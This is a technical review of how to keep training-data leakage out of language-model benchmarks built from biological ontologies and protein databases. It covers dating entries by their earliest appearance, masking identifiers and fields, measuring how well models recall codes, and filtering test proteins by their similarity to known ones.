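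The test also measures reading more than knowledge, because the prompt includes an article with the answer. Mistral-7B gave the exact answer 65.4% of the time with just that article, but only 7.3% of the time with seven unrelated articles added.

### Where a changed fact can still be old

Wu and colleagues call their questions strictly contamination-free, but that claim depends on the cutoffs they used, three of which are estimates. The five older models were released between July and September 2023, at least six months after the latest facts used to test them. A tester who used release dates as the threshold would have to reject all the questions for those models.

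A fact can also become public before its start date. One AntiLeakBench question concerns Alexander Stubb, who became president of Finland in 2024. News outlets reported his election before he took office, so a model whose training data ended between the two events could know the answer. Transfers, appointments and company mergers are also often announced before they take effect. Testers should use the date of the announcement.

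Linked questions have another weakness because only the first fact has to be new. For example, a question about the spouse of Finland's president relies on the new fact that Stubb is president, but he was already married when he took office. If the question is about the citizenship of the head coach of an American football player's team, a model can guess "United States" without knowing which team the player joined.

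The method can't cover most of the facts in a scientific knowledge base. Wu and colleagues chose relations mainly from sport, politics and entertainment, where one answer replaces another on a known date. An enzyme's reaction, like a cell type, has no useful start date. The closest equivalent to a dated change is a correction, such as when a curator changes a protein's recorded function. A tester could ask for the corrected function and count how often models give the old one. But corrections are usually based on a published paper, so the tester would still need the paper's date.

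### Facts dated in the future

Amalvy and Huang avoid curation lag by inventing facts about the future. Their dataset, YAGO 2026, came out in January 2026 and has 4,209 facts dated throughout that year, such as a footballer joining a club on 11 January. A forecasting program called TLogic found patterns in past facts and used them to predict new ones. The researchers removed predictions that broke the knowledge base's rules, such as a city supervising a doctoral student. A language model then wrote a short news-style text for each fact.

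The model reads a text and extracts the subject, relation, object and date. On texts with one fact each, Mistral-7B scored an F1 of 67.9 for real facts from 2022 and 61.9 for the invented ones. When Amalvy and Huang changed only the dates of the real facts, from 2022 to 2026, the score fell to 65.9, so the unfamiliar year explains about a third of the 6-point gap. The rest may be because the model can't recall invented facts from its training, or because those facts are stranger and harder to extract.

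This approach works for extraction because the answer is in the text. The facts only have to be plausible, and most are probably false. When Amalvy and Huang tested TLogic on real facts, the correct answer was among its top ten predictions only about 43% of the time. The same method could test whether a model can extract relationships from a description of an invented cell type, but not whether it can write a correct definition of a real one. The dataset is also public, so later models may train on it.

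### Dating content by its earliest appearance

For real scientific entries, the safest rule is to date the content by its earliest appearance anywhere. For each candidate, the tester should check:

- the entry's own history, including drafts, requests and older entries that curators merged into it
- every paper that the entry cites for the answer, and any preprint of that paper
- other databases that contain the same content
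- automatic annotations that already gave the answer

The earliest of these dates is the one to compare with the cutoff and safety margin. It is easy to miss when entries have been merged. UniProt's *Q8IWY5* page lists four versions of a protein entry from March to December 2003, then its merger into another entry, Q02928. A tester who looked only at the history of Q02928 could miss content that first appeared under Q8IWY5. UniProt keeps the text of each old version, so the tester can see when an annotation first appeared.

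The question and the answer may have become public at different times. A protein's sequence may have been public since 1999, while nobody knew the protein's function until 2025. If the model has to predict the function, the relevant date is when someone first published that function for the protein, even as a computer prediction. The tester should still report when the sequence became public, because researchers have had more time to publish clues about the function if the sequence has been public for long.

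When a source gives only a year, the tester should assume 1 January, the conservative choice. Amalvy and Huang found that most of YAGO's facts for 2022 are dated 1 January, probably because the knowledge base uses that day when the exact date is unknown.

The tester should also report how many candidates each check removes. BioStudyBench, a biology benchmark, excluded 95 candidates because they had earlier preprints. A full account might look like this, with invented numbers:

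| Check | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Entry is newer than the threshold | – | 400 |
| Cited paper is older | 220 | 180 |
| Preprint is older | 30 | 150 |
| Another database or an automatic annotation had the answer | 25 | 125 |

Here, filtering by entry date alone would have kept 275 candidates with older content, or 69% of the total. If a model recalled the answers to 20% of those and correctly inferred half of the rest, keeping them would raise its score by about 7 points.

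The rule can remove almost every new entry. All eight terms in the Cell Ontology's March 2026 release are newer than GPT-5.4's cutoff, but only those based entirely on papers from the last four months of 2025 could pass.

Whether the removed entries matter depends on what the tester wants to know. A curator who wants help turning published papers into entries may not mind if the model has read those papers, as long as it hasn't seen the finished entry. The tester can then report a separate score on the 275 removed entries, if their answers weren't already in another database. To show that the model can work out facts nobody has published, the tester needs the 125 entries that remain.

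## Masking identifiers and fields that carry the answer

The fields of an entry often repeat one another, so even an entry with entirely new content can contain the answer outside the target field. Testers prevent this by masking the fields that would reveal it. In every DRAGON-AI task, Toro and colleagues masked the target field and others such as the identifier, which they call another source of training-data leakage.

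### What the models saw

The table applies this rule to the "mitral cell" entry. The paper does not list the visible fields for the logical definition task, so the last column is partly uncertain.

| Field | Predict relationships | Write text definition | Write logical definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier: CL:1001502 | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Name: mitral cell | shown | shown | shown |
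| Text definition: a large nerve cell that receives signals from smell receptor neurons… | shown | **target** | probably shown |
| "Is a" parent: Interneuron | **target** | shown | not stated |
| Has soma location: OlfactoryBulbMitralCellLayer | **target** | shown | not stated |
| Logical definition (none in the printed entry) | hidden | shown if present | **target** |

The two cells marked "not stated" matter a good deal. A model that can see the parent "epithelium" and the "part of" link to the bronchiole only has to join them to write the logical definition of "epithelium of lobular bronchiole". Testers who run this task should hide both and report that they did.

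The table doesn't include the entry's definition source, MP:0009954, because DRAGON-AI's data format drops it. That code belongs to an older entry about abnormal mitral cells in another ontology, so dropping it removed a possible source of leakage, though Toro and colleagues don't give that as a reason.

*From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* has models write definitions from a term's name and its parents. Its scores are not directly comparable with DRAGON-AI's, because the models in DRAGON-AI could also use the term's other relationships and sometimes a logical definition.

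### Readable names in place of codes

To improve performance, Toro and colleagues also replaced numeric codes with readable names, so CL:1001502 became MitralCell and CL:0000099 became Interneuron. Numeric codes can confuse language models, which tend to invent them, and in early experiments the models did best with human-readable information.

Unlike masking, this renaming adds information. A model can interpret "has soma location UBERON:0004186" only if it has memorized what the code means, but any model can interpret "OlfactoryBulbMitralCellLayer". Renaming therefore also makes comparisons fairer between models that have memorized the codes well and models that haven't.

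Renaming an entry can leak the answer if the name is the target field. In DRAGON-AI's format, the "id" field of the renamed entry contains MitralCell, so blanking only the name leaves the answer in the prompt. The numeric code also remains, in a field called "original_id". The published example prints this code with commas, as CL:1,001,502, so a script that looks for CL:1001502 would miss it.

### How well models recall identifiers

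Bombieri and colleagues gave models the name of a concept and asked for its code. They used the same June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as DRAGON-AI. GPT-4 gave the right code for 12.7% of Gene Ontology terms and 37.5% of the tested entries in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Its accuracy was only 1.3% for Uberon and 0.7% for a sample of Wikidata.

To find out why some codes were easier, they counted the web pages on which each code appeared with its name, then sorted the concepts into 50 groups by that count. GPT-4 was more accurate on groups with higher counts, and for the Gene Ontology the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The models had apparently learned many codes from papers and web pages that quote them, not only from the ontology's own files.

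GPT-4's mistakes suggest some partial knowledge too. Fewer than 8% of its wrong Gene Ontology answers were invented codes, and the rest belonged to other terms in the ontology. On average, the wrong term's name shared about a third of its words with the correct name, compared with 15% for a weaker model, Pythia-12B. Stock phrases such as "regulation of" explain some of the overlap.

Later studies confirm the link with exposure. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested GPT-4o on 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which describes signs of disease. It gave the right identifier for 8.8% of them, and for 17.8% of 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. About half of these Gene Ontology terms had never been used to describe a protein, and models gave the right identifier for only 0.4% of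 that group. For unused terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, the figure was 0.3%. Newly added terms probably resemble the unused ones, since few papers have had time to mention them.

All these tests give the model a name and check whether it recalls the code. In an ontology test, leakage would run the other way, with the model seeing a code and recalling its entry. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, measured both directions and found recall from code to name much weaker. They suggest this is because papers usually give the name before the code, so models learn to predict the code from the name.

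Some identifiers are abbreviations rather than arbitrary numbers. The gene symbol TP53, for example, is short for "tumor protein p53". In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) found that GPT-4 gave the right symbol for 95% of protein names, regardless of how often the symbol appeared in the literature. It also gave the right UniProt code for 46% of about 4,000 heavily studied human proteins.

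| Identifiers | Model | Name to code | Code to name | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | GPT-4 | 37.5% | – | Bombieri and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology, all parts | GPT-4 | 12.7% | – | Bombieri and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology, parts of the cell | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 18.4% | Pericharla and colleagues |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.2% | Pericharla and colleagues |
| UniProt codes | GPT-4 | 46% | – | Do and colleagues |
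| Gene symbols | GPT-4o | 95.3% | 59.7% | Pericharla and colleagues |

The 35.6% in the third row is twice what Hier and colleagues found for the same model and part of the Gene Ontology, probably because the studies tested different terms. Pericharla and colleagues used 1,839 terms, almost exactly the number left in the larger set after unused terms are removed. On those remaining terms, the results of Hier and colleagues imply an accuracy of about 39%. A tester who quotes a recall rate should therefore check whether the sample includes rare terms.

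For masking, a gene symbol should count as a name, so it must be hidden whenever the protein's name is hidden. If the model can see the name, showing the symbol too adds little.

Recent models still make up codes. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), an account of a training workshop for curators, describes invented ontology codes and references as common with chat models and recommends giving the model a tool for looking codes up.

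However, current models can recall how some knowledge bases are organised. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, asked seven models to write database queries from memory, with no tools. A query works only if it uses the knowledge base's own labels for classes and properties. Claude Sonnet 5.5's queries returned exactly the right answer for 53.7% of questions about UniProt and 46.0% about Rhea, the database of biochemical reactions. The model recalled UniProt's data far less well than its organisation, getting only 4.9% of the UniProt questions right when it answered them directly from memory.

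Some of that success may come from guessing, because UniProt uses readable property names such as "maximum". Sonnet also scored 46.3% on a small corporate dataset, which may have been in its training data or just easy to guess.

### What happens when testers hide the codes

The most direct evidence on masking comes from *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 11 open models turn questions such as "Who developed Skype?" into Wikidata queries. In one version, the prompt listed the real Wikidata codes with their names, such as Q40984 for Skype and P178 for developer. In the masked version, the names stayed visible, but random numbers replaced the codes (6211 for Skype and 1548 for developer) and the prompt no longer mentioned Wikidata. A program put the real codes back before running the query.

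Nothing that a person would need was missing from the masked prompt, yet most models did worse. These are results for 460 questions from a popular test set:

| Model | Real codes | Random numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 61% | 46% | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56% | 50% | 6 |
| Mistral-Small | 52% | 33% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 35% | 5 |

Recall could explain the drop, if the real codes helped the models reproduce queries from their training data. But the masked prompt also differed in other ways. It used the same prefix for things and properties, which have separate prefixes in Wikidata, and a model that can't identify Wikidata as the target of its query can't follow Wikidata's conventions.

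Results on a second test set point towards these other causes. Gashkov and colleagues chose it because it is rarely used, so models should have memorized less of it. If recall alone explained the drops, masking should have lowered scores less there. Instead, Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 24 correct answers out of 155 to 2, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 16 to 1. Those questions are also harder, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but the result is a good reason not to treat the drops in the table as a measure of memorization.

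Orzechowski and colleagues went further and masked both the codes and the names in a copy of Rhea. When the models could query this copy as they worked, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 68.3%, and that of Qwen3.8, an open model, fell from 92.1% to 30.0%. When the models had to write queries for it from memory, none scored above 1.3%, which is close to what one would expect if the masking worked. The falls in accuracy when models could query the database are harder to interpret, because a person would also struggle with a database of chemical reactions in which every name is a meaningless string.

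A tester who wants to remove recall without making the task harder should therefore start by hiding only the codes. Even then, masking reduces the cues for recall but can't prove that a model never saw the original, as Orzechowski and colleagues point out about their own masked data.

### Why mask a code that the model cannot have seen?

A code created after a model's training data ended can't be in that data, and the model can't work it out from other codes. Pericharla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 200 pairs of Gene Ontology names and codes. It learned the right code for a further 77% of those names, but for names outside the training set, it gained correct codes for only 0.7% and lost them for 1.8%. With gene symbols, which resemble the names, the model also improved on pairs it had not been trained on.

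Masking the identifier therefore seems to provide no protection when the test set is truly new. There are four possible reasons to do it anyway.

**The dates may be wrong.** DRAGON-AI documents that some of its test terms predate a model's stated cutoff. The following estimate of how much their codes would help is an inference. Suppose again that 17 of the 50 Environment Ontology terms predate the cutoff, and that a code lets the model recall the entry 18.4% of the time, the highest rate in the table for an ontology. The model would recall about three entries. If it would have got half of them right without the codes, its score would rise by 3 points. At the Human Phenotype Ontology's rate of 0.2%, the gain would be practically zero.

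Even the 3 points is probably too high, because the models in DRAGON-AI always received the term's name, which usually helps a model recall a memorized entry more than the number does.

**In some ontologies, an identifier's number may hint at the entry's topic or age.** In the Human Phenotype Ontology, the neurological terms seizure (HP:0001250), ataxia (HP:0001251) and tremor (HP:0001337) have nearby numbers. But related terms can also have distant numbers, as with "kidney development" (GO:0001822) and "kidney morphogenesis" (GO:0060993) in the Gene Ontology.

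Hier and colleagues found that models were much better at recalling Human Phenotype Ontology codes that begin with 000. They suggest that the models split these digits into convenient pieces. The models may instead recall these codes better because low numbers belong to older terms, which people have had longer to quote. The analysis accounted for how often papers mention each code, but not for copies elsewhere on the web. The effect almost disappeared in the Gene Ontology.

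It is only an inference that a model can use such patterns to place a new code, and one result counts against it. Pericharla and colleagues compared a Llama model's internal representations of names and codes, and found that for both ontologies a code was no closer to its own name than to any other. I doubt a hint from the number would matter in DRAGON-AI's tasks, since "mitral cell" already gives the model far more information about the topic than 1001502 could.

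**Linked codes can point to old entries.** A new cell type may have a parent that is twenty years old. The recall studies show that models know some old codes, so a model may well recognise the parent's. This is a leak if the linked entry contains the answer, as the source of a definition might, but not if the tester meant to show the parent anyway. I know of no experiment that measures this risk, so its size is a guess. It is still a better argument for masking than the first two because it applies even when every date is correct.

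A model with a search tool can use a code to find the exact entry. *Agents for Everyone* describes lookup tools for ontology codes, so this risk is documented for models with access to them. The risk did not arise in DRAGON-AI's main tests, where the models received only the examples the system chose for them.

Leaving the identifier out of the prompt also brings the test closer to real use, regardless of leakage. An editor who wants help with a new term has a name and perhaps some notes, but doesn't need an identifier yet. DRAGON-AI's intended input, for example, can be as little as the name "hydroxyprolinuria".

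Masking also keeps comparisons between old and new terms fair. If a tester runs a control on older terms and leaves their codes in the prompt, those codes can remind the model of what it learned about the terms, which new codes can't do. The prompt would then account for part of the gap between the two scores.

These reasons justify masking new identifiers, mainly because it takes almost no effort, but they don't justify relying on it. If the dates are badly wrong, hiding the code won't make the test valid, because the name is still visible.

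### Using identifiers to detect leakage

Codes can also be used to detect leakage. Before the main test, the tester can give the model each new term's name and ask for its code. Since the model can't deduce an arbitrary number, a correct answer is strong evidence that it has seen the entry, and that either the entry's date or the training cutoff is wrong.

Lucky guesses are rare. Even a model given the right block of 1,000 numbers for each of 50 terms would have only about a 5% chance of guessing at least one number correctly.

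This check is not very sensitive, though. At the 0.4% recall rate for unused Gene Ontology terms, a model that had seen all 490 of DRAGON-AI's test terms would be expected to give the correct code for only about two. A tester should take any correct code seriously, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the terms.

Bombieri and colleagues offer a way to check whether a model has memorized a correct code. They repeated the same question with different settings and in different languages, and found that models answered more consistently for codes that are common on the web. A correct code that a model gives every time is more likely to be memorized than one it gives once in ten attempts.

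### The other fields

For most fields, leakage occurs because the field contains all or part of the answer, which the model can copy or rephrase without relying on memory. Whether a field should stay depends on which field is the target. Most of the judgements in this table are inferences from how ontologies are built, not experimental results.

| Field | What it can reveal | Tasks most affected | Treatment |
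|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a memorized or searchable entry | all | remove |
| Synonyms | the name itself, or an older name that the model knows | name, text definition | remove for the name task; otherwise keep only if editors would have them |
| Cross-references | a matching entry in another knowledge base | all | remove |
| Literature citations and definition sources | the paper or entry from which the editor took the wording | text definition | remove |
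| Text definition | the parent and other relationships in words | relationships, logical definition | keep if the task is to extract them; otherwise remove |
| Logical definition | the parent and other relationships in formal terms | relationships | remove; keep for text definitions only if editors would have it |
| Parents | the first half of a logical definition | logical definition | remove; keep for text definitions |
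| Other relationships | the second half of a logical definition, or the term's own name | logical definition, name | remove for logical definitions; replace the telltale words for names |
| Editor names, dates and links to requests | the project, the subject area or a public draft | all | remove |

DRAGON-AI gives a useful number only for logical definitions. Toro and colleagues note that in many biological ontologies, software assigns parents to around half of the terms by reasoning from their logical definitions. The logical reasoner's recall was 33.7%, so models that saw the same logical statements in the relationship task could have deduced about a third of the parents by applying rules. Hiding the logical definition therefore probably prevented much more leakage than hiding the identifier.

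The logical definition can be a fair input in another task, where an editor may write it first and want a sentence that expresses it. DRAGON-AI allowed this input, so its definition scores partly measure how well models put formal statements into words. Models had less information for terms without a logical definition, so a tester could report scores for the two groups separately.

Synonyms are the hardest case. The Cell Ontology's request form asks for them, so a real editor will often have some, and hiding them makes the test less realistic. But a synonym may be much older than the entry. If researchers wrote about a cell under another name for ten years, that name can help the model use everything in its training data about the cell. The best solution is to run the test with and without synonyms when there is money for both, and to hide them when there isn't.

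Cross-references and citations are easier to judge. They help readers check an entry, but a model doesn't need them to write a definition or choose a parent. To test whether a model can summarise a paper, the tester should supply the paper's text to every model, because a bare citation favours models that were trained on it.

Editor names and dates are usually harmless, but a name might suggest a subject area if one specialist adds all the terms on kidneys. Links to public requests are riskier, because the request may contain a draft of the definition.

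### Removing a field completely

Removal is the simplest treatment, but it doesn't work when the model needs to refer to other entries. In the relationship task, for example, the model has to name a parent that exists. The tester then needs a replacement for each code. Readable names, as in DRAGON-AI, suit tests in which the meaning of the linked terms is a fair clue. The random numbers of Gashkov and colleagues suit tests in which the model sees a list of candidates and their names. In either case, the tester should:

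1. Give each code one replacement and use it everywhere, including in the examples.
2. Store the list of replacements where the model cannot see it.
3. Translate the model's answers back into real codes before scoring them.
4. Search the finished prompts for anything that should be gone.

The search in the fourth step should cover the code with a colon, with an underscore (the form used in web addresses) and without its prefix. If the name is hidden, the search should also cover its plural and its joined-up form, such as MitralCell. If the definition is hidden, searching for any run of about eight words from it will find copies in comments or in similar entries.

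### Measuring what masking achieves

Neither the main text of DRAGON-AI nor its *Supplementary Material* reports a test with the identifiers left in, so readers can't tell whether masking them changed any score. Leaving them in might even have made the results worse, since Toro and colleagues had found that numeric codes can confuse models. The *Supplementary Material* does describe other changes to the prompt. In one of these, the model first wrote its own description of the term, which was then fed back to it. This lowered GPT-4's F1 for relationships from 0.58 to 0.54 and raised GPT-3.5's from 0.51 to 0.54.

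A tester could check whether codes inform or distract the model by running three versions of each prompt: one with the real code, one with no code, and one with a random code that the ontology has never used. If the model does better with the real code than with the random one, it is getting information from the real code. If it does worse with either code than with none, the codes are distracting it. Without the random version, the tester couldn't separate the two effects.

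Because every version uses the same terms, a modest test set is enough to detect a fairly small effect. If a share *d* of the answers changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two versions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores is about

1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

for *n* terms. If one answer in ten changes, the margin is about 3 points for all 490 DRAGON-AI terms and 9 points for a single set of 50. The relationship task is the cheapest place to try it, since a program can score the answers and no expert has to grade them.

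## What a model can recognise or infer from the visible fields

Masking hides the fields that contain the answer, but the remaining fields can still help a model. Suppose a tester shows a model only the amino-acid sequence of a protein that is new to UniProt and asks what the protein does. The model may recognise the protein and recall its function from an earlier paper. It may give the function of a close relative that was in its training data. Or it may infer the function by checking whether the sequence has an amino acid that a certain kind of enzyme needs at a particular position.

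The answer may be the same each time, but only some of these routes count as leakage:

| How the model gets the answer | Is it leakage? |
|---|---|
| Recognises the entry and recalls the answer | yes |
| Knows a close relative and adapts its answer | only if the test is meant to cover entries unlike any known ones |
| Applies a general rule or pattern | no, though it can make the test too easy |

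How to treat the middle row depends on what the tester wants to know. Curators often annotate a protein by comparing it with its relatives, so a tool that does the same is useful to them. But a researcher who claims a model can explain entirely unfamiliar proteins has to rule out relatives.

### Names that contain the definition

A model can write some definitions almost word for word from the term's name alone, without having seen the entry. Toro and colleagues illustrate DRAGON-AI with one such term, "hydroxyprolinuria", from the Human Phenotype Ontology. The ending "-uria" means "in the urine", and hydroxyproline is an amino acid. The ontology's definition, as given on the *Hydroxyprolinuria* page of MedGen, a US government medical genetics database, is "an increased concentration of 4-hydroxy-L-proline in the urine".

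The examples that DRAGON-AI retrieves make this even easier. For hydroxyprolinuria, Toro and colleagues show a retrieved example, "cystathioninuria", defined as "excretion of excessive amounts of cystathionine in the urine". To write the new definition, the model only has to replace "cystathionine" with "hydroxyproline". It can also copy the example's parent, "Aminoaciduria".

Inferring an answer from a term's name and related terms isn't leakage, because an editor would have the same name and could look up the same related terms. But a high score on terms with descriptive names shows only that the model can follow a pattern. "Mitral cell" is harder because the cell is named for its resemblance to a bishop's mitre, which doesn't indicate that it carries signals about smell. A tester could therefore report scores for terms with descriptive names separately from the rest.

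### Replacing words with nonsense

One way to stop a model from using what it knows about a word is to replace the word. Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, did this with WordNet, a database of English words arranged in a hierarchy. They replaced the names of concepts related to sweets, football and musical instruments with invented words wherever the names appeared, including in the definitions of other concepts. "Macaron" became "twiglomptoroa", and the start of its definition changed from a sweet meringue-based confection to a "becsverdecoroa meringue-based becsverdecoroal".

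In the taxonomy task, a model saw the names and definitions of two concepts and had to decide whether the first was a kind of the second. Renaming everything consistently doesn't change the correct answers. These are the F1 scores for the sweets:

| Model | Real words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.945 | 0.566 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.940 | 0.446 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.898 | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.750 | 0.444 |
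| Falcon-40B | 0.598 | 0.574 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over the true and false pairs, fell from 93.7% to 53.9% on the nonsense words. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models relied on word meanings learned in training rather than reasoning about how the concepts were related.

The fall in score after renaming isn't evidence that the models had memorized WordNet. Renaming stops them from using any memory of the entries, but it also stops them from using ordinary knowledge of English, such as what "confection" means, which an ontology editor also needs. Either loss could have lowered the score.

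Some of the questions with nonsense words may also have been impossible to answer, because the correct answers included indirect links. Suppose WordNet places macarons under confections and confections under desserts, and the question is whether a macaron is a dessert. With real words, a model can supply the missing step. With nonsense words, it sees the definitions of "macaron" and "dessert" but not that of "confection", so nothing in the prompt may connect them.

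A second experiment suggests that missing information explains only part of the fall. Mai and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B further on half of the concepts in each set and tested it on the remaining links. On the nonsense sweets, its F1 rose from 0.500 to 0.796, compared with 0.897 for the same model trained and tested on real words. The prompts must therefore have contained much of what the model needed. Some of the gain may have come from learning the invented vocabulary, but scores generally also rose when the model trained on one nonsense subject and took the test on another. (Training on music and testing on sweets was the exception.)

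The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is more informative when the tester applies it to both old and new entries. Renaming removes the meanings of words in both groups, but it can disrupt recall only for the old entries. If renaming lowers the score by 30 points on old entries and 24 on new ones, recall may account for the extra 6 points, assuming the two groups depend equally on word meanings.

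### New protein structures with and without known relatives

Proteins are useful for studying the effect of relatives because software can measure how similar two sequences are. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave four language models the sequences of 30 structures that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) had released from August 2026. Mungall is also a co-author of DRAGON-AI.

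The sample had 15 "matched" entries, for which the PDB had released at least 20 similar proteins before June, and 15 "unmatched" entries, for which it had released none. Two proteins counted as similar if at least 30% of their amino acids were identical when aligned. One human protein appeared four times among the unmatched entries, so that group contained only 12 different proteins.

The models had two structural tasks. They labelled each part of the chain as a helix, a strand or neither, which is called secondary structure. They also listed 20 pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but touch when the protein folds. The scores are percentages:

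| Model | Secondary structure, unmatched | Secondary structure, matched | Contacts, unmatched | Contacts, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76 | 82 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73 | 78 | 19 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69 | 79 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 58 | 8 | 10 |

For the unmatched proteins, giving every position the same label would score 57% at best, and randomly chosen pairs would be right 2% of the time. The three newer models did much better, so they can't have relied entirely on close relatives with known structures. They did better still on the matched proteins, which suggests relatives help. But the groups are small, and the matched proteins may belong to families whose structures are easier to predict.

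The average for the unmatched group also combines very different results. Four of the 12 proteins accounted for 56 of Fable's 82 correct contacts. Three of those four belong to known enzyme families, so Fable may have used distant relatives that fall below the 30% threshold. It got no contacts right for two other proteins, one of which was an enzyme designed by scientists.

An unmatched protein may still be familiar to a model. Eight of the 12 were already in UniProt, so their sequences were public before their structures. This matters most for a third task, in which the models named each protein's function, because the UniProt entry or a paper could already have stated it.

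Fable correctly identified a plant protein, AtDUC1, as a probable protein-cutting enzyme and "possibly a deubiquitinase". But a preprint had described the protein's family as deubiquitinases in December 2025, eight months before the PDB released the structure. Mungall and Joachimiak did not search for earlier descriptions of the other unmatched proteins, and they don't know the models' training cutoffs. The release dates therefore don't rule out that the models recalled the functions.

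### Recognising a protein from its sequence

The same study includes a clearer case of recognition. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Some proteins have the shape of a kinase but have lost this activity. Mungall and Joachimiak selected 20 proteins named as inactive kinases in Swiss-Prot, showed the models only the sequences, and asked whether each protein was active.

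Fable and Opus 5.5 each called 18 of the 20 proteins inactive, and Neon called 19 of them inactive. In 17 of those answers from Fable, 17 from Opus 5.5 and all 19 from Neon, the name the model gave the protein already included "inactive" or "pseudokinase". Mungall and Joachimiak conclude that the set mostly measures recall of the database entry. Hiding the name and identifier did not prevent this, because the models could identify the protein from the sequence they had to analyse.

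A published experiment contradicts the Swiss-Prot names of two of the 20, the plant proteins RLK902 and RKL1. Their kinase domains attached phosphate to themselves in a test tube, yet all four models called both proteins inactive, as Swiss-Prot does. Repeating an error in the answer key is often evidence of recall, but the evidence is weaker here because Swiss-Prot's label for RLK902 is itself a prediction, which a model could also have made from the sequence.

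The models' answers didn't always match the database. Swiss-Prot lists the worm protein kin-32 as inactive because of a laboratory test, although its sequence has the usual features of a working kinase. The three newer models' answers cited those features and classified the protein as active.

A tester can separate recall of a label from analysis of the sequence by changing the sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak took 38 active enzymes and replaced an amino acid that the enzyme needs for its reaction. As a control, they made the same kind of replacement at a position with no known role. These are the shares that each Claude model called active:

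| Model | Original | Important position changed | Other position changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 38 of 38 | 3 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 38 | 8 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34 of 38 | 45 of 58 | 50 of 58 |

A model that recognised the enzyme and repeated its label would have called all the altered versions active. Fable and Opus 5.5 clearly responded to the change, but they may still have recognised the original protein and recalled which positions matter, so the result may reflect both recall and inference. Nobody tested the altered proteins in a laboratory, but the control doesn't depend on whether they were inactive, because it measures only whether the model's answer changes with the right part of the sequence.

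A tester could apply the same idea to ontologies by changing a cell type's location from one brain region to another and asking the model for a definition. If the model writes the original location, it is probably recalling the entry, whereas if it writes the new one, it is using the field in the prompt.

Asking a model whether it recognises a protein is much less useful. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise four of the 12 unmatched proteins, more than any other model, and had the worst structural scores. Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise none.

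### How unfamiliar are new database entries?

New entries may be less novel than their dates suggest. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) examined this in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* using ESM-2, which Meta trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each of 300 Swiss-Prot entries created in 2026 and had ESM-2 fill them in.

They then measured how close each protein was to older ones. ESM-2 represents a protein as a long list of numbers, which Pizzochero and Ratti scaled to length 1. Their score is

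*S* = *D* / √2

where *D* is the average distance from the new protein to its *k* nearest neighbours in the training data. A score of 0 means that the protein coincides with known ones, and a score of 1 means that its representation has nothing in common with theirs. Across the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median score was 0.16 for the single nearest neighbour and 0.22 for the nearest 1,000.

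Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most new proteins lie close to those in the model's training data. They compared the new proteins with a sample of only 10,000 older sequences, so the distances to the full training data would be even smaller.

However, the numbers don't show that the new proteins have close evolutionary relatives. The nearest 1,000 sequences are a tenth of the random sample, and no protein is likely to be closely related to that many of them. ESM-2 may represent unrelated proteins as fairly similar. A comparison with shuffled sequences would have shown how low a score has to be to indicate real similarity. The results also leave out the amino acids that ESM-2 got wrong, which may come from less familiar proteins.

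Philosophers of science distinguish predicting evidence from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to evidence already in hand. Pizzochero and Ratti also argue that a correct answer on an unseen input is mostly accommodation if the input has the same patterns as the training data. This standard is reasonable for claims of scientific discovery but too strict as a definition of leakage, because an editor wants a model to apply familiar patterns to new terms.

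### Filtering by similarity

If a test is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar proteins, the tester can filter out close relatives. The usual method is:

1. Align each test sequence with the sequences in the training data.
2. Calculate the identity, which is the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid.
3. Calculate the coverage, which is the share of a sequence that the alignment includes.
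4. Remove one member of every pair that exceeds both thresholds.

A common identity threshold is 30%, because proteins above it usually have similar structures. Coverage matters because two unrelated proteins can match over a short stretch. For example, if 180 of a protein's 200 positions align with another protein and 63 of those are identical, the identity is 35% and the coverage is 90%. With thresholds of 30% identity and 80% coverage, the pair is too similar.

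A developer can remove relatives of the test sequences from the training data, but an outside tester has to remove the test sequences that have such relatives, or report them separately as Mungall and Joachimiak did. Without access to the training data, the tester can compare the test sequences only with public databases.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained RumiFold, a language model that predicts protein structures and answers questions about function. For one training stage, they started with 638,317 sequences from five sources and removed any with at least 30% identity and 80% coverage to a protein in several test sets. The filter removed 365,157 sequences, or 57%.

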